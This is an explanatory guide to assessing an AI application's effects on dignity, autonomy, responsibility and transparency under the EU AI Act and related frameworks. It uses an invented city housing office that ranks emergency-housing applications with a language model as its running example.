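# Assessing an AI application's effects on dignity, autonomy, responsibility and transparency

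## What the assessment asks and what the law requires

An impact assessment of an AI application is a structured judgement about how the application may affect people. Ideally, an organisation makes it before using the application on anyone. When the assessment concerns human values such as dignity, autonomy, responsibility and transparency, the assessor asks whether the application harms a value, whether the organisation's countermeasures have reduced the harm, and whether the organisation may accept the harm that remains. Each answer depends on the previous one, because the assessor needs to state what the harm was and how large it was before showing that it has shrunk, and the organisation needs to know how much harm remains before it can sensibly accept it.

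Suppose that a city's housing office uses a language model, software that has learned from large amounts of text to read and write, to rank applications for emergency housing support. The *AI application* includes the model, the software around it, the officers who read the ranking and the office in which they act on it. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 uses a narrower term, "AI system", which it defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions (European Commission, *Article 3*). The wider term is better for judging effects on values, because the same software can do quite different damage in an office where someone reads every file than in one where officers read only the top of the list.

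The *provider* is whoever develops the application or places it on the market. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in its own work, here the city. An *affected person* is anyone whom the outputs concern. This includes a woman far down the list, even if she has never seen the software, and the children who would move in with her.

A *value* is something that people hold to matter for themselves or for society. Some values are also *fundamental rights*, meaning that a constitution or the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees them. *Risk* combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and the AI Act defines it in nearly the same way. *Initial risk* is the risk before anybody takes measures to reduce it, and *residual risk* is what remains afterwards. A claim of improvement compares the two, so it is unreliable if the assessor estimated them for different people, harms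 or periods.

### Where the practice comes from

This kind of assessment predates its use on AI. Its oldest strand is technology assessment, which studies a technology's wider consequences to help the people who have to decide about it. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995, and several European parliaments have similar offices. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty that AI assessors have inherited from this field. People can still change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, changing it has become expensive.

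Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, made the problem part of engineering. Designers were expected to identify which values a system affects, ask the people concerned, and examine how particular technical features support or obstruct those values. Friedman and colleagues also counted people who never use the system but are affected by its results, which is why "affected person" includes more than users.

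The other two strands are legal. Human rights impact assessment developed around business. Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should identify and act on the harm that their products and operations may do to people's rights. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before they process personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. *Fundamental rights impact assessments*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), traces the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment to both. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) treat impact assessments as a "genre" and examine whether the AI Act's version is adequate to safeguard human rights.

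The assessment draws on two legal models. A data protection assessment starts from a processing operation, while a human rights assessment starts from the people who may be harmed. An assessor who uses only the data protection model will probably find privacy and security problems, because it was designed to find them, but may miss other problems, such as an applicant never learning why the office turned her down.

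From these strands, governments and standards bodies have made a number of ready-made instruments:

- The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which the European Commission's expert group on AI published in 2020, is a self-assessment questionnaire organised around seven requirements, among them human oversight, transparency and accountability.
- UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment turns the organisation's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI into questions for the people who develop or buy a system, with public bodies chiefly in mind.
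- HUDERIA, which a committee of the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, is a non-binding method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is a voluntary international standard on how an organisation should carry out and document an impact assessment of an AI system.
- The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which researchers at Utrecht University wrote in 2021, takes a project team through a structured discussion of an algorithm's purpose, data, use and effects on rights.
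- Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scored questionnaire, compulsory for federal departments that automate administrative decisions, and the score places the system in one of four impact levels.

Other guides cover the European duty specifically. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, has five phases and is written mainly for public authorities, so it is the closest fit for a city housing office.

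### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring. The next covers high-risk uses, which are lawful under certain conditions and are subject to most of the Act's duties. A system can be high-risk because it serves one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (stand-alone systems) or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that other EU safety law already covers.

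Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services. A tool that ranks requests for emergency housing very probably belongs there. However, the Act contains a filter that allows a provider to conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) wants authorities to apply the filter narrowly. It also wants a broad reading of "AI system", because simpler software can discriminate too. This is plainly right from the applicant's side, because a low ranking affects her chance of housing in the same way whether it came from a language model or a simple points formula.

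*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes six categories of actor in the law. The provider and the deployer matter most for an assessment of values. Their main duties for a high-risk system are as follows.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Manages risk throughout the system's life | Monitors the system in use; suspends it and reports if it may present a risk |
| Data | Checks training and testing data for quality and bias | Makes sure that input data under its control are relevant and representative |
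| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Gives the task to people with the competence, training and authority for it |
| Records | Writes technical documentation and instructions; builds in automatic logs | Follows the instructions; keeps the logs for at least six months |
| Before use | Shows conformity with the Act and registers the system | Registers its use, if it is a public authority; in certain cases assesses the effects on fundamental rights |
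| Affected persons | Supplies information that the deployer needs | Tells people that the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them |

The split follows what each side can know. The vendor knows how the model behaves in tests but doesn't know the city's applicants, while the city knows its applicants but cannot inspect the model. The weakness is that harm can arise from how the model and the city's use of it interact. For example, officers may defer to a ranking that the vendor meant as a rough aid, and each side can then show that its own documentation is in order.

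The deployer's last duty before use is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under Article 27. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services when they use Annex III systems, except those in critical infrastructure. It also applies to deployers who use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary company that sorts job applications with a high-risk system does not have to do an assessment. The assessment must describe the use, the people it will affect, the risks to them and the precautions.

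According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the duty applies to the first use of the system, and the deployer must update the information when it goes out of date. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one made by the provider. Relying on a vendor's general assessment would be a poor choice for the housing tool, because such an assessment cannot cover how one city's officers treat the list. The deployer must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

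An organisation can hold both roles without planning to. Under the legal definitions set out by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, a provider is also anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name. A city that commissions a ranking tool from a contractor and runs it as its own may therefore have the duties in both columns of the table. The same can apply to a city that uses a general-purpose chatbot for the high-risk task of ranking applicants.

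### What changed in 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's co-legislators adopted the law on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also lists it as in force (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

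According to the text published by the Council of the EU, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The stated reasons for the delay are that the technical standards providers were to follow came late and the national authorities were set up late. The FRIA is one of the postponed requirements, so no deployer has to carry one out before 2 December 2027.

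For systems already in use, the wait can be longer. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system that entered service before the new starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. If the invented city started using its tool in January 2027 and didn't change the design, the full set of high-risk duties could start to apply more than three and a half years after the first family was listed. It is also not obvious how an assessment tied to "first use" applies to a tool that has already been in use for years.

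Despite the delay, the tool is already subject to equality law, administrative law, the AI Act's original prohibitions and the duty to assess data protection risks. A further prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

Under the old Article 27(4), a FRIA had to "complement" a data protection assessment that already met some of its requirements. Under the new wording, the deployer may refer to the relevant parts of that assessment or include them in the FRIA. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, carries the same text. This saves deployers from writing the same description twice, but they must still assess fundamental rights. The danger is that they will copy from the data protection assessment and overlook its gaps, since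 it need not contain much on, for instance, how an applicant can contest her place in the queue.

The other change concerns organisations that turn somebody else's general system into a high-risk one and so become its provider. The original provider must now give them adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A single line in the terms of use may therefore leave the city with a provider's duties but without the information it needs to fulfil them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the other amendments marked against the 2024 wording.

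Article 27 also obliges the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, to produce a template for the FRIA. As of December 2026 it exists only as a draft. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, the European Commission invites comments until 15 January 2027 and seeks deployers to try the draft on their own systems. An explanatory notice, also a draft, covers who must do an assessment and when. Once the template is final, deployers who must do an assessment will have to use it. A city that starts now can use the draft's questions, which follow the structure of Article 27, but should expect to move its answers into a different form later.

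### Why a lawful application can still fail

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, proposed the elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), well before the official draft. His later advice for EU-funded researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), separates two standards of acceptability: whether an AI solution fits the ethical values of the groups among whom it will operate, and whether it respects the rights of the individuals it affects. Ethical values can vary from town to town, but these rights do not depend on local approval, and a court can enforce them.

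An application can meet the legal standard and still fail the ethical one. For example, the AI Act did not prohibit "nudification" tools until 2 December 2026, although other laws covered some of their uses. The recitals of the amending regulation justify the ban partly by the severe risk that these tools pose to victims' dignity and personal autonomy. The injury to the people in the pictures was the same before the ban, and others had already made the value judgement behind it. Before that date, an assessor who looked only for a breach of the AI Act would have missed this harm.

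Not all values are rights. Of the four here, only human dignity has its own article in the EU Charter. The law protects autonomy piecemeal, through privacy, bodily integrity and the freedoms. It protects transparency through specific entitlements to information and reasons, and responsibility mostly through duties on organisations and remedies for people they have wronged. Lasek-Markey and Hogan count 23 rights that the AI Act identifies and argue that the effects of AI reach beyond them. A longer list of rights would help but would still not cover everything. If the housing officers followed every rule but over two years lost the habit of judging need for themselves, it would be hard to name a right that anyone had lost. Yet nobody in the office could take more than formal responsibility for a ranking.

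It is just as easy to mistake ethical approval for legality. Most residents of the city might think it fair to favour families who have lived there longest, and an ethics panel drawn from those residents might agree. The rule is still discrimination if it shuts out people of foreign origin without sufficient justification. According to DigiMed, a site of his university, Mantelero holds that a rights assessment should complement the ethical one in AI research because it has its own methods. The same reasoning applies to a housing office. Its assessors need to record the two judgements separately, because a breach of a right can stop the tool however well it scores on values, and a finding that the tool is lawful doesn't settle whether the city ought to rank people this way at all.

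## Describing the application and deciding how deeply to assess it

The city in the invented example receives 10,000 applications for emergency housing support a year, of which 2,000 are urgent. A language model ranks each application and drafts reasons for the rank, and a caseworker confirms the result. An assessor also needs details such as what happens to a household with a low rank, how long the caseworker spends on each file, and how the office handled applications before it used the model.

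### Purpose, alternatives and what the output decides

The description should begin with the purpose, stated as a result for people. "Reaching the 2,000 urgent households sooner" is a better statement of purpose than "processing applications with AI", which only names the tool. It gives the office a result to check later without assuming that the office needs AI to achieve it.

Spread evenly, 10,000 applications a year come to about 40 per working day, eight of them urgent. A few experienced caseworkers could probably skim 40 files every morning. The office could also use a simple points formula, or ask on the form where the household will sleep tonight. Doing without AI can also cause harm, because if the office now reads files in order of arrival, urgent households already wait behind less urgent ones. The assessor should describe that harm as carefully as any harm from the model. The Treasury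 Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored questionnaire, includes questions about the reasons for automating and the expected benefits.

The assessor should next describe what the output decides. A caseworker confirms every rank, but the rank still sets the order in which caseworkers open the files. If the model wrongly puts a household near the bottom, the household loses days waiting, even if the caseworker corrects the mistake as soon as she reads the file. The drafted reasons matter too, because a caseworker who reads them before the file will tend to look for what they mention. Writing only that "a human confirms the output" would omit both effects. The assessor should record what the caseworker sees first, how many ranks she confirms in a day, whether she can reorder the list, and whether disagreeing with the model creates extra work for her.

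The setting includes how people apply, in which languages, how many staff are on duty and what the office does when the software fails. For the technical side, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the AI Assessment Catalog of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, provides a short set of questions. They cover the task, the inputs and outputs, the surrounding system and the part people play in running it. They also cover the other contexts in which someone could use the application, and those in which nobody should. This last question is easy to skip, but someone could be tempted to use a ranking of urgency for a fraud investigation or a budget cut, so the city should rule out such uses before the ranking exists.

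### The legal checklist

Article 27(1) of the AI Act lists six things that a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) must contain. The list is a decent checklist even for a deployer who has no legal duty to do a FRIA. It is reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Article 27(1) requires | What the housing office would write |
|---|---|
| (a) The deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | The path from an application's arrival to a confirmed rank, including what the caseworker can change |
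| (b) The period and frequency of use | Every application, 10,000 a year, with a date on which the city decides whether to continue |
| (c) The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, their households, and groups that the model may rank worse than others |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them, taking the provider's information into account | For example, an urgent household waits because the model ranked it low |
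| (e) How human oversight works, according to the instructions for use | Who confirms ranks, with how much time, training and authority |
| (f) What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Who can move a household up, how fast, and who hears a complaint |

Item (b) matters because it shows how many households a seemingly rare mistake would affect. At this volume, a mistake that affected one in a hundred urgent households would affect 20 a year.

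The list has gaps, though. It starts after the decision to use AI has been made, so it doesn't cover alternatives or whether the tool is worth having. Item (e) covers oversight and item (f) covers what happens after a harm, but no item expressly calls for other ways of making the harm less likely, such as changing the application form. None of the six items requires the deployer to speak to the people concerned.

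### Why the model is the wrong unit

The assessor should look at the application in its setting because the harm an algorithm can do depends on how it is used. *From Principles to Practice*, a framework by the German-led, interdisciplinary AI Ethics Impact Group, gives the example of a recommendation algorithm that can select clothing advertisements, search results, job advertisements, election advertisements, or the patients who get access to a medicine. The possible harm ranges from an unsuitable piece of clothing to a missed treatment, and testing the algorithm alone could not reveal that difference.

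Poretschkin and colleagues also assess the whole application rather than the model alone. They examine how it turns inputs into outputs in a given context, including the software that prepares the data and checks the results. However, they limit the application to its software and leave out the caseworker, whose habits are the reason a rank leads to a delay.

Tests of the model are still useful. If it processes some kinds of writing less accurately than others, every application that uses it will have that defect, and the vendor can find it more easily than any city can. The city should ask for the results and treat them as evidence about one component of the application.

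### Finding and consulting the people affected

The simplest way to find affected persons is to start with the person the output is about and work outwards. An applicant's rank affects her and her household, and may affect the sister on whose floor they are sleeping. It also affects other applicants, because moving one person up the ranking moves someone else down. Caseworkers are affected persons too, because the tool changes their job. The hardest people to find are those who leave no data, such as a man who gave up on the online form and so has no rank.

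The assessor then makes a second pass, group by group. Poretschkin and colleagues start from the characteristics in German equality law (ethnic origin, gender, religion or ideology, disability, age and sexual identity) and expect the assessor to add groups that the particular context puts at risk. For emergency housing, these would include people without a fixed address, people writing in a second language and people fleeing violence. The model ranks what applicants write, so a woman who plays down her danger because she fears who might read the form may well end up low on the list.

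The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe people who apply for essential public benefits as typically dependent on those benefits and vulnerable in relation to the authority. By that description, nearly all 10,000 applicants are vulnerable, so a box marked "vulnerable groups: yes" is useless. The assessor has to work out which applicants are more exposed than the rest, and to what.

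Consultation gives the office knowledge it lacks. Staff at a shelter may know which emergencies people describe badly on paper. Former applicants can judge whether they would have dared to complain. Caseworkers know whether anyone would have time to overrule the model on a busy day. Consultation can also change the application's purpose, for instance if applicants turn out to care more about hearing something within a day than about their exact place in the queue.

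The law requires little consultation with affected people. Recital 96 of the AI Act, which isn't binding, only suggests that deployers involve representatives of affected groups. Under the GDPR, an organisation doing a data protection impact assessment must seek the views of the people concerned only "where appropriate". A city could therefore file a complete FRIA without talking to any applicants.

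The Fraunhofer catalogue sets a more useful standard. Poretschkin and colleagues want documentation of whether the relevant groups received a description of the application, whether the developers compared several designs where possible, and whether anyone assessed the arguments in the groups' statements. The Canadian questionnaire covers who took part, at what stage, whether they raised concerns and how the department will handle the feedback.

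Even so, consultation easily becomes a formality. The AI Ethics Impact Group warns that a purely process-based approach may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. A list of meetings doesn't show whether anybody listened. A better record gives each objection and what the city changed in response, or why it changed nothing. The date of the consultation also matters, because once the city has signed the contract, participants can discuss the wording of letters but hardly whether to buy the tool.

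People in the middle of a housing emergency have more urgent things to do than attend workshops, so former applicants and advice organisations usually have to stand in for them. These stand-ins are likely to be more articulate and less frightened than the people they represent. Participants also cannot tell the city how often the model misranks an urgent case, which only testing can show.

### Three ways to decide how deep to go

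A full assessment takes time, so an assessor needs a way to decide which applications need one. The three screening methods below differ in what they rate and in what happens after the rating.

| | Fraunhofer catalogue | Matrix of harm and dependence | Canadian questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor rates | Possible damage, separately for fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection | How bad the harm could be, and how far people depend on the decision | 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on measures, worth up to 77 |
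| Result | Low, medium or high protection need for each dimension | One class from 0 to 4 | One level from I to IV, with upper limits at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the risk points |
| Effect of the lowest result | The assessor drops the dimension | The application needs no ethics rating | Only basic duties apply |
| Effect of the highest result | The dimension may need special attention | Nobody may use AI for this | The strictest requirements apply |

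In the Fraunhofer catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues assign a high protection need for fairness to any application that controls access to essential services, which includes the housing tool. Its protection need for autonomy and control is probably high too. One of their examples of a high need is a university admissions tool whose applicants don't know about it, and a housing applicant who doesn't know that a model ranked her is in much the same position. They rule out a low rating for reliability, reasoning that if errors didn't matter, random outputs would do just as well.

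The rating for transparency is less clear. The need is high if the application would be useless without transparency or would break the law. Otherwise, the rating depends mostly on how much harder the application is to use without an explanation. If the city argues that a rank is not yet a legal decision and so needs no reasons, it might manage to rate the need only "medium". The applicant's interest in knowing why she is waiting counts for little unless a law backs it.

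The catalogue's great advantage is that it directs effort to particular values before its second phase, in which the developer uses measures and tests to argue that the risks are acceptable. But its six dimensions fit this purpose imperfectly. Dignity has no dimension of its own and is covered under autonomy. Poretschkin and colleagues explicitly exclude the loss of skills at work and decisions for which no particular person is clearly responsible. The measure on involving affected groups belongs to autonomy and control, so an assessor who rates that dimension low also loses the catalogue's prompt to consult anyone.

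**The matrix of harm and dependence.** The AI Ethics Impact Group takes its matrix from Krafft and Zweig, who proposed it in 2019. One axis shows the intensity of the possible harm: the effect on fundamental rights and social justice, the number of people affected, and the effect on society as a whole. The other shows how far people depend on the decision, and has three parts:

- *Control* is higher where a person meaningfully filters what the system produces.
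- *Switchability* is the ability to use another system or avoid the decision altogether.
- *Redress* is the ability to challenge or correct a decision, including the time that this takes.

The group rejects multiplying damage by probability because the product could be the same for a likely soaking without an umbrella and an unlikely nuclear accident.

For the housing tool, the possible harm is high, at least for the 2,000 urgent households. Applicants cannot switch, since there is only one city housing office. They can complain, but a correction that takes three weeks is of little use to a family with nowhere to sleep. Only the caseworker's confirmation lowers their dependence on the tool. If the caseworker meaningfully checks the result before confirming it, class 2 is defensible, and the city would have to disclose the input data to an audience the regulator chooses and make claims about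 quality verifiable. If the caseworker confirms results as a matter of routine, the tool belongs in class 3.

The difference matters because in class 3 the group would permit only algorithmic decisions that at least a panel of experts can understand within a reasonable time. It would be hard for a language model to meet that condition, because fluent reasons on the screen don't prove what produced the rank. The city might then have to use a points formula instead.

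Of the three methods, this one best accounts for an applicant who has no alternative. Its weakness is that the boundaries between classes are somewhat vague. The group admits this and wants people from many disciplines to help define them. A single class also doesn't show which value is at risk.

The Canadian questionnaire appears to be the most exact method. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat allots at most 52 points to the impact on people and 8 to the type of decision. If the housing tool got all 60, it would have about 36% of the 169 available points, which means Level II, "moderate impact". To reach Level III, it would need roughly 26 more points from the sections on the project, the system, the algorithm and the data. The data section alone is worth 55 points, more than the section on impact. Even if every answer about harm to applicants is the worst possible, whether the tool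 is rated Level II or III therefore depends heavily on matters such as the security classification of its data.

Two scoring rules make a low result even easier to get. First, a department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, which in the risk sections means the lowest risk. A city that has never asked its vendor how the model works could therefore score lower than one that asked and got a worrying reply. Second, a department that earns at least 80% of the points for measures may deduct 15% from its risk score. It can reach 80% without consulting anybody, because consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points. The deduction would move a project with 95 risk points from Level III to Level II. It also mixes up initial and residual risk just when the department is supposed to find out which measures it needs.

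The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* changes over time, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team in charge calls it a work in progress. An older version had 126 risk points and gave consultation only 2 of the 46 points for measures. The tool has an advantage over the other two methods because departments must publish their results, so outsiders can challenge them. For example, readers of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* can see that a machine-learning tool for the employment insurance workload scored 30 points, which put it in Level I, and can ask how a social insurance system got that score. At that level, the directive required no peer review and no notice specific to the impact level.

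For the housing office, the matrix is the best guide to the overall depth, and it indicates a thorough assessment. The assessor can then use the catalogue's ratings to decide where to put the most work, provided that they add dignity and responsibility by hand. Unknown answers should count as high. The office should also choose its measure of harm before screening the application, since it could otherwise pick one that puts the application in a lower class.

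### When a provider may argue that a use is not high-risk

Whether the AI Act's duties apply depends on Annex III, not on any of these methods. Its entry on public assistance, in the wording given by Springlex (2024), mentions eligibility and the granting or withdrawal of benefits, but not ranking. A vendor might therefore argue that the entry does not cover a tool that only ranks eligible people. The European Commission rejects that reading in its draft guidelines, which list a system that evaluates social housing applications for eligibility, urgency and priority as an example of a high-risk system.

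A provider can still try Article 6(3), the filter for listed systems that pose no significant risk. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of something that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
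- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

On the Commission's narrow reading, the housing tool meets none of the four conditions. Ranking involves a judgement about the content, so it is more than a narrow procedure. The model runs before the caseworker starts, so there is no completed human assessment to improve or compare. Drafting reasons for a specific case goes beyond preparation. Even if the tool met one of the conditions, the filter is unavailable to any system that profiles people by evaluating personal aspects such as their health or economic situation. It is hard to see how anyone could rank housing emergencies without doing that. A provider cannot escape the high-risk class simply by requiring a caseworker's involvement. Nor can it do so by splitting the ranking into modules that each look harmless, since the Commission would assess them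 together.

The provider makes this assessment itself, before the system goes on the market or into service. It must still register the system in an EU database, though with less information since the 2026 amendments, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Authorities can overrule the assessment, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Until they overrule it, the high-risk duties, including the FRIA, do not apply to the provider or the deployer.

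That matters most for more modest tools. Suppose the vendor sold the city a version that only summarises each application. The European Commission would exempt a comparable tool for medical reports if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. In a busy office, a caseworker may read only the summary, and if it leaves out an eviction date, the family waits just as long as if it had been ranked low. The exemption is based on the provider's intended use, but the harm depends on what the office actually does. The Commission encourages deployers to check the EU database to see whether a vendor has used the exemption. A city that finds such an entry should still screen the tool, starting with how its caseworkers will use the summaries.

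## Turning a value into criteria that can be checked

An assessor cannot check the housing tool for responsibility or transparency just by looking at its rankings. The AI Ethics Impact Group's 2020 report, whose matrix helped to settle the depth of the assessment, also sets out a method for turning such values into criteria that can be checked. The method, called VCIO, links values, criteria, indicators and observables, and builds on work by the German philosopher Christoph Hubig.

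### From a value to an observable

A *value* names a general concern, such as transparency. A *criterion* is a condition that defines when the value is fulfilled or violated. People usually cannot see directly whether a criterion holds, so they choose a sign to check instead. This sign is called an *indicator* and is normally worded as a question. The *observable* is the fact that answers the question.

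One complete chain in the group's report begins with transparency, by which the group means that people can explain and interpret the system, including its data. One criterion for this is disclosure of where the data sets come from. An indicator for that criterion is the question "Is the data's origin documented?" The report grades three possible answers, from best to worst:

- The organisation logs all training and operating data comprehensively and keeps track of the versions of its data sets.
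- An intermediary, such as the data supplier, does the logging and version control.
- There is no logging, and nobody controls or documents the data in any way.

The assessor finds out which answer is true, records its grade, and works back up through the indicators and criteria to the value. Most criteria need several indicators, and one indicator can apply to several criteria.

Nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. The group illustrates this with Hubig's example of a lake. Everyone wants good water, but they need different things from it. People who drink from the lake want little phosphate in it, while people who fish there want more because a low level is worse for the fish. Both sides can agree on the value and on the phosphate reading, but the reading is neither good nor bad until someone has chosen between drinking water and fish. The group concludes that all four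 levels involve value judgements and that people have to debate each one.

In 2022 the VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also develops standards, turned the method into a detailed specification. The specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), uses a scale from A to G. An A for data origin now requires structured datasheets recording who collected the data and how they collected and later handled it. This is easier to check than "comprehensive logging", although a complete datasheet can describe poor data.

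### Combining the grades

Someone also has to decide how to combine the separate grades into a judgement on the value. One way is to average them, as schools do with marks, so that a B in one maths test makes up for a D in another. The alternative is to set minimum requirements, as in water quality ratings, where too much phosphate lowers the rating however good the salt level is.

The AI Ethics Impact Group recommends minimum requirements because it regards each indicator as a necessary condition, so good results on other indicators cannot make up for a poor one. If an organisation checks its system for bias but does nothing about the bias it finds, the people affected are no better off than if it had never checked. Averaging the indicators would still raise the organisation's score for doing the check.

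The same thing could happen in the housing office. Suppose the office earns an A for telling applicants about corrections, an A for its request form and an A for letting caseworkers change a rank, but a D for speed, because corrections arrive after families have lost their homes. If an A counts as four points and a D as one, the average is 3.25, roughly a B. But the three good grades do not help a family whose correction came too late. The office would fail if it were required to earn at least a B for speed.

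Averages across people can also mislead. If nine households get a correction the same day and a tenth waits 30 days, the mean wait is three days. The report might describe that wait as prompt, and the tenth household might be the one that wrote in a second language. The assessor should look at the longest waits and who had them.

Minimum requirements have drawbacks too. The group admits that they give a provider little reason to exceed the minimum on any indicator, and suggests adding a "+" to the rating for those who do. Minimum requirements also depend on a good list of indicators. The group's list for transparency includes whether people have access to the model's hyperparameters, the settings that govern how it learns. A housing applicant doesn't need these, so it would be odd for a poor grade on that indicator to decide the rating. Hauschke and Hildebrandt address this by separating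 "anchor" indicators, which determine whether a criterion is met at all, from indicators that only measure how well it is met.

The people setting the minimum levels can assign each observable a level on the value's scale, or they can start with an overall grade and work out what it should require of each observable. Either way, the group wants extensive negotiation with everyone who has a stake in the result.

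It also proposes to keep the rating separate from the context. Software that predicts reoffending would get the same grades whether a court used it for parole or a prison used it to plan support after release, and the matrix of harm and dependence would determine the minimum grades for each use. This works for properties of the software but works badly for some of the group's own indicators, such as whether the operating institution has assigned responsibilities, because a vendor cannot know that before the sale. The housing office would have to grade those indicators itself.

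### The German standard for low-risk AI

The model is now used mainly in the MISSION KI Quality Standard for Low-Risk AI, a voluntary German standard from November 2025. According to *Verifiable AI quality* (VDE, 2025), VDE developed the standard with PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and Fraunhofer IAIS, whose assessment catalogue is one of its sources. It is meant mainly for start-ups and smaller companies whose systems fall below the AI Act's high-risk threshold.

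The OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in the organisation's catalogue of AI tools, gives the fullest description. The standard it describes has six dimensions: reliability, transparency, non-discrimination, human oversight and control, security against AI-specific attacks, and data quality and protection. A company first describes the use case, including its purpose, components, interfaces and setting. It then rates the protection need of each requirement as high, moderate or low. At this stage it may drop dimensions that matter little to the use case, such as non-discrimination for software that optimises power distribution, but it must keep reliability.

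Next, the company works through a VCIO catalogue and grades each observable from A to D. It should support the grades with documents and technical tests that others could verify. Depending on the grade, the standard calls for particular analyses, measures already in place or an explicit acceptance of the remaining risk. For each criterion, the combined grade must reach the level that the protection need requires, which is an A when the need is high. The company records the result in a report that covers only the assessed version of the system. The result lapses if the purpose changes, outside conditions change materially or someone significantly modifies the system.

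The OECD describes the outcome as a plausibility check. A pass means that the documented measures appear appropriate to the needs, and the standard does not quantify the residual risk. The company rates its own needs, chooses its evidence and awards its own grades, and external validation is optional. According to VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the VDE sells support for the process, starting with a workshop where its consultants and the customer prepare the needs analysis together.

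Of the four values, only transparency has its own dimension. Autonomy falls under human oversight and control, which includes people's capacity to act. This probably protects the caseworker more than an applicant who never uses the software. Responsibility falls under documentation and oversight. That is a loss compared with the 2020 report, which treated accountability as a separate value, with indicators for such things as an ombudsperson and money for compensation.

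Dignity has no dimension of its own, though the rules on discrimination and personal data protect parts of it. It was already missing from the group's six values. Hauschke and Hildebrandt count injury to people's dignity as harm, but dignity isn't one of their five values. A company could therefore pass every part of the MISSION KI test without anyone considering whether its product humiliates people.

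The city's ranking tool is almost certainly high-risk, so the MISSION KI standard doesn't cover it. But the vendor of a more modest tool, such as one that only summarises applications, might offer the city a MISSION KI report. The city should compare the use case in the report with what its caseworkers actually do, and ask for the evidence behind each A grade. *AI Certification* (2021), which examined the EU's early plans for low-risk applications, concluded that voluntary self-certification needs clear and strong penalties for false claims. A city can create such a penalty by writing the grades into the contract.

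### Who decides what a value means

*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) raises the most serious objection to all such methods. It argues that fundamental rights and social values are ambiguous, so anyone who picks an interpretation, metric or threshold is making a moral and political choice, even if it looks technical.

Human dignity and privacy both have competing interpretations. Some engineers measure privacy as anonymity, using k-anonymity, which requires each record to match at least k − 1 others in the features that could identify someone. German constitutional law also protects people's freedom to act and to form their own identity without fearing what others will do with their data. The owner of a data set can threaten that freedom even if the data set scores well on k-anonymity.

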